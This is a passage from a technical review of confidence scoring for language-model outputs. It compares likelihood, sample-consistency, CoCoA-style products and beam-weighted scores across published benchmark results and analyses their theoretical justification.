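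The theoretical defence starts from scoring rules, which penalise a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty. Most research on uncertainty in generated text assumes the logarithmic rule, which leads to entropy. Aichberger and colleagues replace it with the zero-one rule, whose penalty is 0 if the outcome is the forecast's most probable output and 1 otherwise. If y* is the most probable output, the expected penalty under the model's own distribution is

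1 − p(y* | x)

Under zero-one loss, the minimum Bayes risk is 1 − p(y* | x), where y* is the most likely output for input x. Using −log p(y* | x) instead ranks inputs in the same order. Researchers had already used this score as a baseline, called maximum sequence probability, but without a theoretical justification.

The derivation by Aichberger and colleagues also includes uncertainty about the model's weights. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6. Three of four equally plausible models have that same top answer, but the fourth prefers an answer to which the first model gives only 0.1. The total uncertainty is one minus the average probability that the first model gives to these four top answers (0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1), or 0.525. The model's own distribution contributes 0.4, and doubt about which model is right contributes 0.125. Aichberger and colleagues drop the second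 part because it is hard to estimate, so their practical score relies entirely on one model, as ordinary expected utility does.

Finding y* exactly is also impractical, as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) notes while accepting the theoretical argument. Aichberger and colleagues therefore use the likelihood of the greedy output. They tested this approximation on artificial distributions small enough for a program to check every sequence, with vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens and sequences of two to four tokens. Greedy decoding reliably found the most probable sequence in all but one setting.

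In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests of real translation models, greedy decoding usually missed the most probable translation, which was often empty. The artificial sequences all had a fixed length, so an empty output could not be the most probable. If computed exactly as defined, the minimum zero-one risk for a real translation system would often depend on the probability of an empty output that the system never shows to anyone.

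The formula 1 − p(y | x) gives the zero-one risk of any string y, whether or not y is the most probable one. The greedy score therefore measures the risk of the answer the user sees, and doesn't have to be justified as an approximation.

In an experiment on TriviaQA, the likelihood of the greedy output separated right answers from wrong ones better than the likelihood of a random sample did, and beam search improved on it slightly. Aichberger and colleagues conclude that better approximations of the most probable output give better confidence scores. But they seem to have judged the greedy answer in every case, so the random sample's likelihood was often that of a different answer from the one they judged. That mismatch could also explain why the random sample did worse.

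The defence gives likelihood the same kind of theoretical justification as entropy, but it does not show that zero-one loss is the right loss. Zero-one loss counts every paraphrase as a complete failure, which few users of a translation system would do.

### What likelihood leaves out

The most serious objection to likelihood is still that the probability of an answer is split among its paraphrases. This problem is small for multiple-choice questions, where each answer is one token, and large for translations and summaries.

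Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores meaning, and they sketch a version that uses one minus the probability of the most likely group of outputs with the same meaning. This version is a form of the expected utility that likelihood was meant to replace. It also requires several samples, which removes likelihood's computational advantage. They leave open whether anyone can approximate it with little compute.

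A related objection is that likelihood does not show what the alternatives are. Suppose the returned output has a probability of 0.3 for each of two questions. For the first question, the remaining 0.7 belongs to other phrasings of the same answer. For the second, it belongs to contradictory answers. The two questions are equally uncertain when measured by likelihood.

Vashurin and colleagues also object that likelihood depends on a well-calibrated model. They are right, but the objection also applies to expected utility, which uses the same model's probabilities. Expected utility has an advantage here only if the model's probabilities for meanings are more accurate than its probabilities for exact strings.

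Rescaling likelihood to a fixed range does not remove its dependence on length. Hobelsberger and colleagues convert −log p into a confidence between 0 and 1 by capping it at the 98th percentile of their test set and rescaling the capped values. This makes the numbers easier to read but, apart from ties at the cap, keeps the same order, so long outputs still rank low. The confidence also depends on the other outputs in the test set, so a deployed system would have to fix the limits in advance.

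### Multiplying likelihood by disagreement

CoCoA stands for "Confidence and Consistency-based Approaches". Vashurin and colleagues start from a loss with two factors:

loss(y, y') = u(y | x) · (1 − s(y, y'))

Here s is a similarity between 0 and 1, and u is the model's uncertainty about the returned output y. It can be −log p, −log p per token, mean token entropy or 1 − p. Because u does not depend on the hypothetical right answer y', it comes out of the average, and the estimated Bayes risk is

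U(y) = u(y | x) · (1/M) · [(1 − s(y, y₁)) + … + (1 − s(y, y_M))]

The system generates its answer, usually by greedy decoding, and records the token probabilities. It then samples M more outputs, measures how dissimilar the answer is to each, and multiplies the average dissimilarity by u. The method therefore takes about as much compute as a consistency score, plus one multiplication.

The two inputs that likelihood and expected utility ranked in opposite orders show how much depends on u. The output for input A had a likelihood of 0.05 and an average similarity of 0.65 to the other outputs, compared with 0.20 and 0.40 for input B.

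| Input | Average dissimilarity | −log p | Product with −log p | 1 − p | Product with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 3.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.61 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

If u is −log p, B is slightly more certain than A, which agrees with likelihood alone. If u is 1 − p, A is clearly more certain, which agrees with expected utility. The two versions of u rank outputs identically on their own, but can rank them differently when multiplied by another factor.

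### Is the product really a Bayes risk?

The combined score is formally a Bayes risk, but that alone proves little. The step that takes u out of the average works for any quantity that does not depend on the right answer. If the loss were the number of letters in y, the Bayes risk would also be the number of letters in y. Vashurin and colleagues also allow the minimum to be taken over a single candidate, which makes every score of this form a minimum Bayes risk. The label is informative only if the loss describes something a user could lose.

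Such a user is hard to find. Suppose someone is given a completely wrong date for an appointment, so the answer's similarity to the right one is 0. With −log p, the loss is 3.0 if the model gave its answer a probability of 0.05, and 1.6 if it gave 0.20, but the user misses the appointment either way. Switching to a model that assigns different probabilities would also change the loss for the same mistake. In decision theory, a loss describes consequences and is kept separate from the probabilities that represent beliefs, but this loss also depends on the model's probabilities.

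Any users who dislike unusual wording would presumably dislike it in a right answer too, but CoCoA's loss is zero whenever the output matches the right answer.

The product with 1 − p can also be read as exactly the average of a loss that itself contains no probabilities. In this reading, two right answers are drawn independently from the model. The user loses nothing if the output is identical to the first, and otherwise loses the output's dissimilarity to the second. But this requires two unrelated right answers to the same question, which no ordinary task has.

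The product is therefore a heuristic in decision-theoretic form. Multiplying by u changes the units, so an owner can't compare the product directly with the loss from abstaining and has to set the threshold from data. For example, if abstaining has a loss of 0.40 on the dissimilarity scale, the system should answer input A, whose expected dissimilarity is 0.35, but A's product of 1.05 can't be compared with 0.40 in this way.

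A system can also choose its answer by one criterion and decide whether to abstain by another. In one of their set-ups, Vashurin and colleagues return the sample with the highest average similarity to the others, then score it with the product. The main reason for using expected utility was that a system should abstain by the same standard it uses to choose, and that argument does not apply to this combination.

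A heuristic can still rank outputs well, and multiplying the factors has an advantage over adding them. Doubling u for every output doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged, so there is no weight to tune between the factors. In a sum, the scale of u matters. A long output may have a −log p of 50, so dissimilarity, which never exceeds 1, hardly affects the total.

Vashurin and colleagues found that sums generally did worse than products and suggest that addition neglects the interaction between the factors. A simpler explanation may be that −log p and dissimilarity differ in scale. For Mistral 7B on XSUM summaries, adding dissimilarity to −log p gave a PRR of 0.290, almost the same as the 0.287 for −log p alone. When they used −log p per token, which is much smaller, the sum and the product were within 0.03 of each other on all seven data sets.

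The logarithm is usually justified by numerical stability, but it also keeps likelihood from losing its effect on the score for long outputs. A long output has such a small p that 1 − p is practically 1, so without the logarithm the product reduces to dissimilarity alone. The PRR values for greedy summaries on XSUM show this effect.

| Model | Dissimilarity alone | Product with 1 − p | Product with −log p |
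|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.378 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.257 |

Vashurin and colleagues describe the probability and logarithmic versions as performing similarly overall, which is fair for short answers to questions but not for these summaries. Here the probability version, which is built on the true zero-one risk, adds almost nothing to dissimilarity. The logarithmic version's gain comes from differences between very small probabilities, which hardly matter under zero-one loss.

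### When one factor is close to zero

Multiplying −log p by the average dissimilarity to the samples gives a small score whenever either factor is small. This helps when the likelihood is low only because the answer has many paraphrases. For example, an output with a probability of 0.003 (−log p = 5.8) and an average dissimilarity of 0.02 scores 0.12. An output with a probability of 0.4 and a dissimilarity of 0.5 scores 0.46, so the paraphrased answer correctly ranks as more certain.

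The same property means that likelihood has no effect on the score when every sample matches the answer perfectly. The product is then 0 however improbable the answer is, so a model that keeps repeating one mistake can get the best possible score.

The reverse case, in which −log p is close to zero but the samples disagree, can hardly occur. If an output has a probability of 0.99, about 99% of the samples will be that output. In general, an output with probability p has an expected dissimilarity of at most 1 − p, provided that identical texts have a similarity of 1. High likelihood therefore implies agreement, but not the other way around.

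Dividing by length removes this protection. An output of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a −log p per token of only 0.05, but the whole text has a probability of 0.6%, so the samples can differ widely. If their average dissimilarity is 0.8, the product is 0.04. The two-token output from the first table has a dissimilarity of just 0.2, but its product is 0.10, so it ranks as less certain.

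For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the larger of the two factors instead of their product. If u is 0.9 and dissimilarity is 0.05, the product is 0.045 but the maximum is 0.9, so the system abstains when either factor is high. This lowers coverage, because the system again abstains on paraphrased answers with low likelihood. It also requires both factors to be on the same scale, which removes the main convenience of multiplication.

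### Predicting disagreement without sampling

Most of CoCoA's computation goes to sampling. The CoCoA Light variant replaces sampling with a small neural network that uses the language model's hidden states, the internal numbers that represent the text as the model processes it, to predict the average dissimilarity.

To train the network, Vashurin and colleagues collect inputs without reference answers. For each input, they generate a greedy output, average its hidden states from a middle layer of the model, and calculate the output's dissimilarity to sampled outputs in the usual way. The network, which has a single hidden layer, learns to predict this dissimilarity from the averaged states. At inference, the system generates one answer, feeds its averaged states to the network, and multiplies the prediction by u.

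The training sets had between 1,461 and 10,000 inputs for each combination of model and data set. With 10,000 inputs and ten samples for each, preparing the targets would take 100,000 extra generations. The method would save as many over the next 10,000 inputs, since each would no longer need ten samples. The method therefore suits a service with steady traffic of one kind better than one that handles a small number of varied requests. It also needs access to hidden states, which rules out most commercial models.

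Vashurin and colleagues report that predicting the dissimilarity loses little compared with full sampling. On French–English translation with Llama, the predicted dissimilarity ranked outputs better than the sampled value, with a PRR of 0.475 against 0.389, possibly because the training targets contain sampling noise and a network trained on many noisy examples tends to learn their average. On MMLU, however, the prediction did worse, with a PRR of 0.279 against 0.391.

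The idea of learning such a score predates CoCoA. In *Towards Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Foks (2023) trained networks to predict the Bayes risk of a candidate translation. Each training target was an estimate from 1,000 samples. For a utility between 0 and 1, such an estimate has a standard error of at most 0.016, compared with up to 0.16 for ten samples. Foks tried several inputs to the networks, including the translation model's hidden states, statistics about its tokens and a few sampled translations.

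The trained networks predicted Bayes risk more accurately than direct estimates from a few samples. When Foks used the networks to choose translations, the process was also faster and the translations were better. A second design, which predicted the whole distribution of a candidate's utilities instead of only the average, gave similar results. Foks also tried to build the best translation directly by adjusting it step by step to raise its expected utility, but this produced nonsense.

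Foks wanted to choose translations faster, not to decide when to abstain. Abstention requires comparing predictions between inputs, so the accuracy of the predicted values matters more for it than the quality of the chosen translations. Each network also learns one utility function, so changing the utility requires preparing new targets and training again.

Learned predictors weaken the argument that only likelihood takes little compute, at least for owners with access to a model's internals. But Foks and Vashurin et al. both train their networks on agreement among the model's own outputs, not on correctness. If the model repeats a mistake in every sample, the training target for that input is low risk, and a perfectly trained network will predict low risk too.

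## Does expected utility rank outputs better than likelihood?

Whether expected utility ranks outputs better than likelihood depends on the task. In tests on small language models, the consistency score, which is expected utility with text similarity as the utility, usually ranks short free-form answers better than likelihood does. Likelihood ranks multiple-choice answers better and has mostly done better on summaries. The two are close in translation. Multiplying the two scores usually works better than using either alone.

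### The largest comparison

Vashurin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison as part of their tests of CoCoA. They used three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B) and seven data sets: four of questions (TriviaQA, CoQA, MMLU and GSM8K), two of translation (French–English and German–English) and one of summaries (XSUM).

Each model generated one greedy output per input, plus further samples at a temperature of 1. A cross-encoder, a neural network that reads two texts together and returns a similarity between 0 and 1, compared the greedy output with each sample. All the scores ranked the same greedy outputs, so differences in output quality cannot explain the results. Quality was accuracy for MMLU and GSM8K, AlignScore against the reference answer for TriviaQA and CoQA, COMET for translation, and AlignScore against the source document for summaries. The table shows PRR up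 to a rejection rate of 50%, averaged over the data sets for each task. The score in the last column is −log p multiplied by the average dissimilarity.

| Task | Model | Consistency | Likelihood | Perplexity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Llama | 0.437 | 0.409 | 0.381 | 0.451 |
| Questions | Mistral | 0.471 | 0.475 | 0.424 | 0.509 |
| Questions | Falcon | 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.456 | 0.511 |
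| Translation | Llama | 0.421 | 0.399 | 0.386 | 0.519 |
| Translation | Mistral | 0.392 | 0.383 | 0.427 | 0.497 |
| Translation | Falcon | 0.416 | 0.356 | 0.450 | 0.505 |
| Summaries | Llama | 0.024 | 0.328 | 0.369 | 0.378 |
| Summaries | Mistral | 0.051 | 0.287 | 0.204 | 0.330 |
| Summaries | Falcon | 0.226 | 0.201 | 0.155 | 0.257 |

The product has the highest PRR in every row. Consistency and likelihood show only tiny differences on questions. In translation, consistency beats likelihood for all three models but loses to perplexity for two of them, and perplexity, like likelihood, needs no extra samples. On summaries, consistency is almost useless for Llama and Mistral.

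Vashurin and colleagues give no error bars. They did not repeat the main experiments because the whole project took about 400 GPU-days, and they argue that 21 pairs of models and data sets amount to 21 independent runs. Those pairs can show whether a result keeps the same direction, but not how much any one figure would change in a second run. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) reports error margins of about 0.02 to 0.04 on most of its own averages over six sets of questions. By that standard, the differences between consistency and likelihood on questions could be noise, but the product's gain in translation and the gap on summaries for Llama and Mistral are too large to be noise.

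The results for questions also differ between data sets. For Llama, consistency beat likelihood on CoQA (0.375 against 0.277), TriviaQA (0.614 against 0.526) and GSM8K (0.368 against 0.324), but scored lower on MMLU, which is multiple-choice (0.391 against 0.508). Excluding MMLU raises consistency's average lead from 0.028 to 0.077 for Llama and from 0.019 to 0.043 for Falcon.

Comparing samples adds little on multiple-choice questions because each answer is a single letter with no paraphrases. Likelihood gives the letter's exact probability, which samples only estimate. The cross-encoder also has to score how similar the letter B is to the letter C, and that score has no sensible meaning.

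Results for a somewhat larger base model, Gemma 3 12B, favour likelihood more. Likelihood beat consistency on five of the seven data sets. The margin was wide on MMLU (PRR of 0.630 against 0.293) and on summaries, where consistency was worse than random rejection (−0.163), but at most 0.015 on TriviaQA, CoQA and German–English translation. Consistency was clearly better on French–English translation (0.452 against 0.315) and somewhat better on GSM8K. The advantage of consistency on free-form questions is therefore uncertain even among base models.

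### When MBR decoding chooses the output

In another set-up, MBR decoding chose the output, so the consistency score was the expected utility used to choose it. This set-up most directly tests expected utility as a confidence score for MBR decoding.

| Task | Model | Consistency | Likelihood | Perplexity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Llama | 0.504 | 0.415 | 0.408 | 0.527 |
| Questions | Mistral | 0.518 | 0.447 | 0.432 | 0.553 |
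| Questions | Falcon | 0.538 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.500 |
| Translation | Llama | 0.365 | 0.404 | 0.421 | 0.496 |
| Translation | Mistral | 0.367 | 0.433 | 0.452 | 0.515 |
| Translation | Falcon | 0.410 | 0.376 | 0.438 | 0.526 |

On question answering, consistency now leads likelihood by 0.07 to 0.13. Most of the change comes from likelihood getting worse on TriviaQA and CoQA. On TriviaQA, likelihood's PRR fell from 0.526 to 0.247 for Llama and from 0.662 to 0.458 for Falcon, while consistency's hardly changed. A likely reason is that a greedy answer usually has the model's most probable wording, so a low likelihood mostly reflects uncertainty about the answer. An answer that MBR decoding picks from random samples may have a rarer wording, which lowers its likelihood even when the model gives the content high probability. On MMLU, where wording doesn't vary, likelihood still ranked outputs better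 than consistency for all three models.

In translation, by contrast, likelihood beat consistency in five of the six combinations of model and language pair, and perplexity beat consistency on average for every model. MBR decoding may narrow the differences that consistency relies on, because it returns the most typical translation from each set of samples, but Vashurin and colleagues did not test this explanation. Mean token entropy did better than likelihood and perplexity in translation, with averages of 0.461 to 0.521, and came close to the product for Falcon.

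The figures for summaries are less reliable. XSUM is the only summary data set, so the overall and detailed results should match, but they give different PRRs for the same scores. Likelihood ranks above consistency for Llama and Mistral in both sets of results, but the ranking for Falcon differs between them.

A confidence score can rank MBR outputs well even when those outputs are poor. For these base models, MBR decoding produced better outputs than greedy decoding in only 3 of the 21 pairs of models and data sets. Switching from greedy to MBR decoding lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 54.8% to 34.6% and the average AlignScore of its summaries from 0.848 to 0.703. Choosing MBR decoding only for its better PRR could therefore give worse answers at the same coverage.

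### Why consistency fails on summaries

The quality measure could explain the failure. AlignScore compares a summary only with the article, which can support many different one-sentence summaries. A faithful summary may therefore resemble few of the samples, and a score that penalises such summaries will have a low PRR under AlignScore.

AlignScore might also favour likelihood. If a base model copies a sentence from the article, each next word is easy to predict, so the likelihood is high, and the copy is almost certain to be faithful. Summaries that copy more would then get higher likelihood and higher AlignScore, whether or not they were good. Vashurin and colleagues did not measure copying, so this is a guess.

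The direct test would be to compare the same greedy summaries with human-written ones, or to ask people to rate them. Vashurin and colleagues repeated their evaluation with other quality measures for question answering and translation, but not for summarization.

Indirect evidence suggests that AlignScore is not the whole explanation. With the same measure, consistency did slightly better than likelihood for Falcon's greedy summaries. For Llama and Mistral, consistency did much better on summaries chosen by MBR decoding than on greedy ones. Even the lower of the two reported versions gives PRRs of 0.146 and 0.211 for the MBR summaries, compared with 0.024 and 0.051 for the greedy ones. Bayes risk over graphs of facts also beat likelihood under AlignScore in experiments by Tomov and colleagues, though that comparison was not quite even.

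Poor samples could be another cause, since a low similarity may mainly reflect bad samples when they are much worse than the output. A random Llama summary had an average AlignScore of 0.608, compared with 0.848 for the greedy summary, and Mistral had a similar gap. Falcon had the smallest gap, 0.734 against 0.842, and was the only one of the three models for which consistency worked reasonably well. This pattern rests on three models, and GSM8K doesn't fit it. Random solutions there were far less accurate than greedy ones, but consistency still beat likelihood for Llama and Falcon.

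The evidence therefore points to a failure of this set-up, in which a general similarity model compares greedy summaries with rough samples and the judge assesses only faithfulness. It does not show that expected utility must fail on summaries. Until someone runs the direct test, an owner who cares about faithfulness has more reason to use likelihood or the product than consistency alone.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

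Fadeeva and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on six sets of questions, two of them multiple-choice, with answers of at most 20 tokens. They scored consistency by comparing the greedy answer with ten samples, using a model that estimates whether one text entails another. They measured answer quality with AlignScore. The table gives average PRRs.

| Model | Likelihood | Perplexity | Consistency | Product |
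|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.410 | 0.452 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.344 | 0.323 | 0.379 | 0.404 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.471 | 0.525 | 0.630 | 0.587 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 0.292 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.314 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.477 | 0.461 |
| Qwen 3 8B, tuned | 0.289 | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.334 |

Consistency beat likelihood by about 0.10 to 0.16 for all three base models, well outside the usual error margins. For tuned Llama and Qwen, the lead shrank to less than 0.04, which is too small to trust, especially since the margins for tuned Qwen are about 0.07. For tuned Gemma, likelihood beat consistency. Every score in the table got worse after tuning, but consistency declined the most.

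The product beat consistency on all three tuned models but, unlike in the larger comparison, on none of the base models. Likelihood therefore seems to add useful information mainly when the samples have become less informative.

One reason may be that ten samples cannot distinguish high degrees of confidence. All ten will match an answer 35% of the time if its probability is 0.90, and 90% of the time if its probability is 0.99. When all ten match, both answers get the same consistency score, but likelihood still separates them. A tuned model that concentrates its probability on one answer will produce many such ties.

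Duplicates were common even before tuning. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten samples per TriviaQA question from the base version of Gemma. About 30 to 50% of samples repeated an earlier one when answers were two to four tokens long, compared with about 17% when answers were eight tokens or longer. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found the resulting ties in a tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Many of its TriviaQA answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero because the samples all had the same meaning.

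Ties cannot fully explain the drop, since Gemma's scores fell much further than Llama's. The 20-token limit might also have cut off full-sentence answers from the tuned models, which would affect both the similarities and the AlignScore. Reporting results separately for the tuned models' short and long answers would help tell these causes apart.

### Two independent tests that disagree

Neither Hobelsberger and colleagues nor Phillips and colleagues developed the scores compared here. Their results seem to contradict each other. Both report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give 0.5.

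Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Likelihood beat consistency on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, by 0.836 to 0.758, and on TriviaQA by 0.841 to 0.793. The product was slightly better than likelihood on SQuAD and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and tied with it on TriviaQA, but likelihood beat the product on GSM8K by 0.838 to 0.786.

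The comparison was not quite fair to consistency. Consistency used five samples at a temperature of 0.7, while the product used ten. It also averaged the similarity between all pairs of samples, rather than between the returned answer and the samples. Likelihood and consistency also ranked different sets of answers, whose accuracy on TriviaQA was 61% and 51%, respectively. The SQuAD result for likelihood depends on only about 34 wrong answers.

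Phillips and colleagues found that comparing samples had a large advantage over likelihood. They compared semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, with the average negative log-likelihood per token. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and two medical question sets, BioASQ and MedicalQA.

| Questions | AUROC, likelihood per token | AUROC, semantic entropy | Excess AURC, likelihood per token | Excess AURC, semantic entropy |
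|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.646 | 0.826 | 0.217 | 0.094 |
| BioASQ | 0.662 | 0.760 | 0.245 | 0.164 |
| MedicalQA | 0.622 | 0.702 | 0.260 | 0.206 |

Excess AURC is a score's AURC minus the oracle's, so lower is better. Each test set had only about 150 questions, but semantic entropy had the lower value for every model on every set, 12 cases in all.

Both teams tested the tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama on TriviaQA, which makes their disagreement easier to trace. The scores based on samples were fairly close, at 0.793 for consistency and 0.884 for semantic entropy. The scores based on likelihood were much further apart, at 0.841 for whole-answer likelihood in the first test and 0.664 for per-token likelihood in the second.

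Dividing by length is therefore a likely cause, since it can hide doubt about a name inside a full sentence. The division should matter less when answers are short and uniform. It made a difference of about 0.02 or less for the tuned models of Fadeeva and colleagues. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a broad benchmark of uncertainty scores, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave answers without explanation, and on one set of questions likelihood had an AUROC of 0.618 and perplexity 0.628. Neither Hobelsberger's nor Phillips's team reported both versions of likelihood, and the two teams used different samples and judges, so length is not a proven explanation. But the results from Phillips and colleagues are better evidence against perplexity than against likelihood.

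### How length and the judge change the ranking

Length can also affect the comparison through the judge. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* showed that a bias shared by the confidence score and the judge distorts results. It tested eight confidence scores with seven ways of judging answers, on four question sets and four models, and the ranking of the scores changed with the judge.

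Confidence scores based only on answer length were competitive when the judge measured word overlap or compared numerical representations of the texts, but they came last when another language model judged correctness. ROUGE-L F1, a common overlap measure, gave longer answers lower marks even if they were right. This kind of judge therefore makes likelihood look better than it is.

Four people then rated each of 450 answers, and language-model judges, including AlignScore, agreed with them best. This makes the TriviaQA and CoQA results from Vashurin and colleagues more credible, because they were scored with AlignScore. The study covers only questions with short reference answers, so it does not show whether AlignScore judges summaries fairly. It also warns that using the same language model for the confidence score and the judge can create a new shared bias. The work of Fadeeva and colleagues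 may have a milder version of this problem, because their similarity model and judge both assess whether one text supports another.

In translation, changing the quality metric affects PRR more than the choice between consistency and likelihood did in the first table. When Vashurin and colleagues replaced COMET with MetricX, another neural measure of translation quality, likelihood's average PRR over the three models fell from 0.379 to 0.227, while perplexity's fell only from 0.421 to 0.376. Likelihood depends more directly on length than perplexity does, so a length bias in COMET would produce this pattern, although they did not test for one. Under MetricX, average similarity over all pairs of samples had a PRR of 0.340, higher than likelihood's but lower than perplexity's.

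Mathematics gives an extreme case. When Falcon answered GSM8K problems with the most probable of several sampled solutions, perplexity had a perfect PRR of 1.000 under the benchmark's own accuracy measure, but 0.156 when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were right. A near-perfect PRR on this task is a reason to check how the grading handles malformed answers before drawing conclusions about the confidence score.

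The choice of similarity function can matter as much as the choice of judge. For Mistral on German–English translation, the product had a PRR of 0.595 with the cross-encoder but 0.445 with AlignScore, slightly below the 0.451 of likelihood alone. With the wrong similarity function, sampling can therefore add computation without improving the ranking.

### Larger models

None of these four comparisons between likelihood and samples includes a model with more than 12 billion parameters. Phillips and colleagues say that larger frontier models may fail in different ways. Wang and Holmes tested larger models but did not compare expected utility with likelihood.

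Likelihood is also harder to interpret for models that reason at length before answering. The likelihood of the whole text mostly reflects how many ways the reasoning could be worded. The likelihood of the final answer alone, given the reasoning, may be close to 1 even if a second attempt would reach a different answer. Sampling complete new attempts captures that variation, which is a reason to expect samples to be more useful for such models, but these experiments do not test this.

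### What ten extra generations buy

A consistency score with ten samples requires eleven generations and ten similarity calculations, while likelihood requires only one generation. The samples can run in parallel, so the delay may be much less than eleven times as long, but generation still takes about eleven times as much computation.

If a system answers 60% of questions correctly, each 0.01 of PRR adds about 0.2 percentage points to its accuracy, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 50%. Rejecting every wrong answer before any correct one, which gives a PRR of 1, would raise that average to about 81%, a gain of 21 points.

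| Change from likelihood alone | Difference in PRR | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, questions, average of the three models of Vashurin and colleagues | 0.014 | 0.3 points |
| Product, questions, same models | 0.037 | 0.8 points |
| Consistency, Gemma 3 4B base, Fadeeva and colleagues | 0.159 | 3.4 points |
| Consistency, Gemma 3 4B tuned, Fadeeva and colleagues | −0.086 | −1.8 points |

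These figures apply the measured PRRs to a hypothetical system, so they show only rough magnitudes. Three points of accuracy might justify ten extra generations for medical questions, but 0.3 points would rarely justify them in any field. The same computation could instead run a model about ten times as large once, which might improve the answers themselves.

In translation, consistency alone ranks outputs only slightly better than likelihood and about as well as perplexity, so drawing samples just to replace likelihood is hard to justify. Multiplying consistency by likelihood raises the average PRR from 0.379 to 0.507 under COMET, the largest gain for any of the three tasks. On summaries, the product raises it from 0.272 to 0.322, but consistency alone lowers it to 0.100.

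A system that already uses MBR decoding has drawn the samples and compared them, so likelihood no longer has the advantage of needing less computation. The system's owner can try consistency, likelihood and their product on the same labelled outputs. A system that normally uses greedy decoding can limit the extra computation by drawing samples only when likelihood is close to the threshold, but it will then miss any mistakes whose likelihood is well above the threshold.

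## Which hypotheses to compare, and which number to use

A consistency score depends on where the other outputs come from and on whether it rates the returned output or the whole hypothesis set. Published results conflict on both choices. For translation, Daheim and colleagues found that sets from beam search were a much worse guide to abstention than sampled sets, and that the beam-based score failed completely with a single model. For short answers to questions, Fadeeva and colleagues found that beam search was usually better. Daheim and colleagues slightly preferred averaging over the whole set, but that average did worse in most other tests.

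### Weighting beam-search outputs by their probability

Samples of short answers contain many duplicates, whereas ten beam-search outputs are always different. But the tenth may be far less probable than the first, so a plain average would give it too much influence. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore weight each beam output bᵢ by its share of the list's total probability:

wᵢ = p(bᵢ | x) / [p(b₁ | x) + … + p(b_M | x)]

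The expected utility of an answer y is then w₁ · u(b₁, y) + … + w_M · u(b_M, y), where M is the number of outputs in the list.

In one of their examples, the question is what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier. Ten samples from the base version of Gemma 3 4B contained five different strings, with "cancer" appearing four times and "breast cancer" three times. In the beam list, "cancer" had a probability of 0.228, "tuberculosis" 0.154 and "breast cancer" 0.089, and the ten outputs together had a probability of 0.64. Tuberculosis did not appear among the samples, but ten samples will miss an answer with a probability of 0.154 about 19% of the time by chance.

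The beam list also distorts the weights. Dividing by 0.64 ignores the strings outside the list and raises the weight of "tuberculosis" from 0.15 to 0.24. The greedy answer, a misspelt "breast cancer", had an average dissimilarity of 0.33 to the samples and 0.53 to the weighted beams. Ferrier did die of breast cancer, so the lower score from the samples was the better one here, but one question is not enough to compare the methods in general.

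The weights also bring likelihood into the score, because a returned answer that is on the list matches itself perfectly and contributes its own weight. Some of the gain from beam search may therefore come from separating highly probable answers that are tied when scored with ten samples. Multiplying by likelihood also separates them. Both the weights and the likelihood require token probabilities.

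Producing the list takes almost no extra computation if the system already uses beam search to produce its answer. Such a system would normally return the top output on the list instead of the greedy answer. When Fadeeva and colleagues scored those top outputs, weighted beams had a higher average PRR than samples for five of their six models. The exception was base Qwen, where weighted beams averaged 0.440 and samples averaged 0.446.

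### How much probability the list must hold

Samples give the right expected dissimilarity on average, but any one set of samples may be unrepresentative. A beam list gives the same result every time, but it ignores all other outputs. Fadeeva and colleagues compare these two kinds of error mathematically.

Let m be the total probability of the outputs on the list. Let D_in be the answer's average dissimilarity to outputs on the list, weighted by probability, and D_out its average dissimilarity to all other outputs. The quantity that both methods try to estimate is

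D = m · D_in + (1 − m) · D_out

The beam estimate is D_in. Subtracting D from it leaves (1 − m) · (D_in − D_out), so the squared error is

beam error = (1 − m)² · (D_in − D_out)²

For M independent samples, the expected squared error is the variance of one dissimilarity divided by the number of samples:

sampling error = σ² / M

Beam search is more accurate whenever the first error is smaller than the second. Nobody can compute D_out, because it covers every string outside the list, so Fadeeva and colleagues look for a condition on m alone. They replace the gap between D_in and D_out with 1, the largest value it can have, and σ² with 1/4, also the largest possible value. This gives

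m > 1 − 1/(2√M)

The threshold is 0.842 for ten outputs and 0.921 for forty. Meeting it does not guarantee that beam search wins, although the paper presents it as sufficient. Assuming the largest gap is safe because it can only overstate the beam error. But assuming the largest variance overstates the sampling error too, which favours beam search. Meeting the threshold therefore shows only that the beam error is below the worst error that sampling could have.

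In one counterexample, the list contains ten outputs with a total probability of 0.85. Every output on the list matches the answer perfectly, and every output outside it has a dissimilarity of 1. The beam error is 0.15², or 0.0225. The variance is 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275, and dividing it by ten gives a sampling error of 0.01275. Sampling therefore has the smaller error even though m is above 0.842.

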